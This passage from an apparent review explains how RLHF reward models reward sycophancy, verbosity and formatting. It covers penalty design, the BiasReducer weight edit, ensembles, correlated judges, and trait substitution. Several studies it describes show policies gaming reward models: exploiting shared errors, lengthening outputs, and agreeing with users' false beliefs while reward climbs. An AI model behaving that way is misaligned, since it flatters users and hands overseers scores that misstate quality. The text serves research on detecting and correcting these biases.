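A separate penalty for every prompt would take too much work and might not carry over to new prompts. The paper therefore also derives a single penalty that keeps the average share constant over all prompts where the user holds a false belief. The trait can still become more common on some of those prompts. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time on each of two prompts, with reward gaps of 0.4 and 0. At β = 0.2, the single penalty is 0.26 points. The average stays at 20%, but agreement rises to 34% on the first prompt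 and falls to 6% on the second.

The larger difficulty is detecting the trait. For sycophancy, the developer has to know which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it. A response can endorse a belief by leaving things out, so even a careful reader may struggle to tell neutrality from mild agreement.

Suppose a detector misses 10% of agreeing responses in the 55% example and makes no other mistakes. The missed responses keep their full score advantage, and RL makes them much more common. If the developer sets the penalty using this detector, actual agreement rises from 20% to 31%, while agreement measured by the detector stays at 18%. At β = 0.05, actual agreement reaches 65% and measured agreement is still 18%. Fairness Reward Models, which score the bias in a chain of reasoning, depend on their labels in the same way.

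*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* doesn't test the penalty in training. It cites an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Nobody has yet measured whether the smallest penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

### Editing the reward model

*BiasReducer* changes the reward model itself. A typical reward model converts a response into a long list of internal numbers, h, and its last layer computes the score as a weighted sum, w · h. *BiasReducer* edits only the weights w, so the rest of the model does not need retraining.

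The researchers first trained a small network to recognise seven traits in h: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It learned from about 54,000 preference pairs and from responses rewritten to strengthen or weaken a trait. For each trait, they then calculated C, the covariance between h and the network's signal for the trait. The edited weights are

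w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

At λ = 1, the new score has no covariance with the trait signal. A smaller λ removes part of the covariance, and a larger one reverses its sign. The researchers chose the λ that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy by more than two percentage points on held-out preference pairs. For a new set of responses, the method picks up to four traits according to how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores. It doesn't require data on which of the responses people prefer.

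The table shows the best-of-N results for RM-Mistral-7B before and after editing. Claude Sonnet 5 rated quality from 1 to 10 and separately judged whether each response was unnecessarily verbose.

| Model and draws | Quality, original | Quality, edited | Verbose, original | Verbose, edited | Words, original | Words, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, N = 16 | 4.84 | 4.97 | 65% | 55% | 246 | 221 |
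| Qwen3-4B, N = 64 | 4.82 | 4.85 | 64% | 55% | 253 | 220 |
| Qwen3-4B, N = 256 | 4.96 | 4.97 | 65% | 59% | 265 | 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, N = 16 | 4.16 | 4.39 | 70% | 57% | 263 | 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, N = 64 | 4.54 | 4.58 | 72% | 57% | 263 | 218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, N = 256 | 4.43 | 4.49 | 74% | 62% | 267 | 225 |

The edited reward model selected shorter and less verbose responses in every case, with no sign of lower quality. But verbosity rose by four or five percentage points between N = 16 and N = 256, at least as much as with the original reward model.

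The researchers also trained both language models with GRPO and tested each on 100 prompts. Training Qwen3-4B with the original reward model raised the share of verbose responses from 53% to 74%, while training with the edited one raised it to 58%. For Llama, sycophancy rose from 6% to 11% with the original and fell to 3% with the edited one. The sycophancy differences amount to only a few responses, so that result is less certain than the one for verbosity.

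The edits raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 8, 18 and 7 percentage points on average. The largest gain was on 1,000 pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response and that response had no more formatting than the other. A reward model that always scored the shorter response higher would get 100% on these pairs, so the gain doesn't show that the edited models handle length correctly.

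The method's main weakness is that covariance doesn't distinguish an unfair bonus for length from a fair reward for detail. If longer answers are often better, reducing the covariance also removes some useful information, which is why the researchers needed to limit how much accuracy was lost. The method also requires access to the reward model's weights and corrects only traits that someone has thought to list.

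### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, combining them should help. Coste and colleagues combined the scores of their five reward models, trained with different seeds, in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-12,500, these ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement showed no over-optimisation in best-of-N, but averaging did when the labels were noisy.

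In RL with noisy labels, the cautious methods still needed a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, but a β of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which removed much of the gain.

These conditions suited ensembles. The gold model that defined quality also supplied the labels, so the only label errors were random flips, without the systematic biases that human labels can contain.

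Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences in two of their three tasks. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times with different random seeds and turned each copy into five reward models. On the Reddit summarisation task, the reward models built from the largest version of T5 averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different copies picked different responses from the same 16 more than half the time.

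Ensembles built from different copies of T5 worked better than those built from a single copy. When a larger reward model scored the best-of-N summaries, those picked by an average single reward model had a win rate of 85.3% over the reference model. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles from one copy and 90% for ensembles from five.

The reward models in an ensemble still shared some errors. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses matched a certain list format. After RL against the ensemble, roughly half of the outputs matched it. The same was true after RL against each of three of the ensemble's five members separately. On the Reddit task, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that RL moves the policy towards unfamiliar responses that all the reward models misjudge in the same way.

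A formula shows how shared errors limit an ensemble. Suppose J reward models have errors of equal variance, with an average correlation c between them. Averaging their scores reduces the error variance as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1) × c)

independent reward models would. As J grows, this approaches 1/c. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for the accuracy of combined models. In the normal-noise model, averaging four reward models with 75% pairwise accuracy raises accuracy to 85% if their errors are independent. If c = 0.5, it reaches only 79%, and even an unlimited number of reward models would reach only 80%.

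Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measured this effect on a small scale and found that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The formula gives an average correlation of about 0.56, at which adding more similar reward models would never raise the equivalent number above 1.8. The estimate is rough because they calculated errors relative to another reward model's scores. Independent errors in those scores look exactly like an error shared by all four models, so the ensemble seems less diverse than it is.

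In another test, Afrin and Shihab compared every combination of five reward models on maths problems, using 32 solutions per problem from a very small language model. Selecting with all five raised the share of correct answers by 2.8 percentage points over an average single reward model, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores reliably beat the plain average. The solution selected with all five was correct for 10% of the problems, whereas a perfect selector would have picked a correct solution for 37%.

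Ensembles don't reliably prevent collapse in RL either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained against the combined judgements of several language models. The policy's accuracy on school maths problems rose at first and then fell, while the combined reward kept rising.

Disagreement between reward models is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. If every reward model gives lists an undeserved bonus of one point, their scores are identical to those of accurate reward models in a world where lists really are one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that no calculation based on the scores alone can reveal an error that all the reward models share.

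Cost is another obstacle to using ensembles. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that they are impractical for many organisations, which typically train one reward model per subject area. Using reward models from different developers avoids repeated training, but their scores need a common scale. Bradley-Terry training also leaves an arbitrary constant in each model's scores for each prompt. These constants don't affect which response has the highest average score, but they can change which one has the highest minimum score.

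### Judges that share the reward model's errors

All these tests need a measure of quality, and errors in that measure can hide the problem. With a pairwise accuracy of 75% and normal noise, the winner of best-of-16 has 1.25 standard deviations of real extra quality and an equally large error in its favour. Suppose a judge's errors are as large as the reward model's and have a correlation of 0.5 with them. The judge's score then counts half of the winner's error as quality, so the measured gain is 1.88 standard deviations instead of 1.25.

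Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this in practice. They evaluated the trained policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data. The PaLM 2 evaluations showed more cases in which further RL made the responses worse.

A judge from a different developer isn't necessarily independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models on legal questions and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. These models answered questions rather than scored responses, but reward models built from similar language models could share misconceptions in the same way.

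Afrin and Shihab show that two quality measures can correct for each other's noise if their errors are independent. The conditions are hard to meet. They found that rankings by two judges from different model families had a Spearman correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. At least one judge was probably a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. For other tasks, people need to judge at least some of the outputs. A gold reward model can't replace them, because it would count a policy as improved for exploiting an error that the gold model shares with the proxy. About 200 blind comparisons between best-of-256 responses and random ones are enough to distinguish a 60% win rate from 50%, with the same significance level and power as before. Raters can share the original annotators' biases, so they should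 include some people who can check facts and some from the groups that the system will serve.

### When a penalty favours another trait

A penalty for one trait can also make another more common. Suppose a language model writes 20% of its answers as lists, 20% as tables and 60% as plain paragraphs. All three are equally good, but the reward model gives lists and tables a bonus of 0.2 points. At β = 0.1, ideal RL raises lists and tables to 42% each. The smallest penalty on lists that brings them back to 20% is 0.10 points. With this penalty, tables rise to 57% and plain paragraphs fall to 23%.

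The developer who tracks only lists would think the problem was solved. *BiasReducer* measures how much its signals for different traits overlap, but doesn't test whether correcting one trait makes selection favour another. Rescoring the same pool and plotting every trait again is therefore worth doing after any correction. Reading some of the new winners alongside random responses to the same prompts may also reveal traits that nobody thought to measure.
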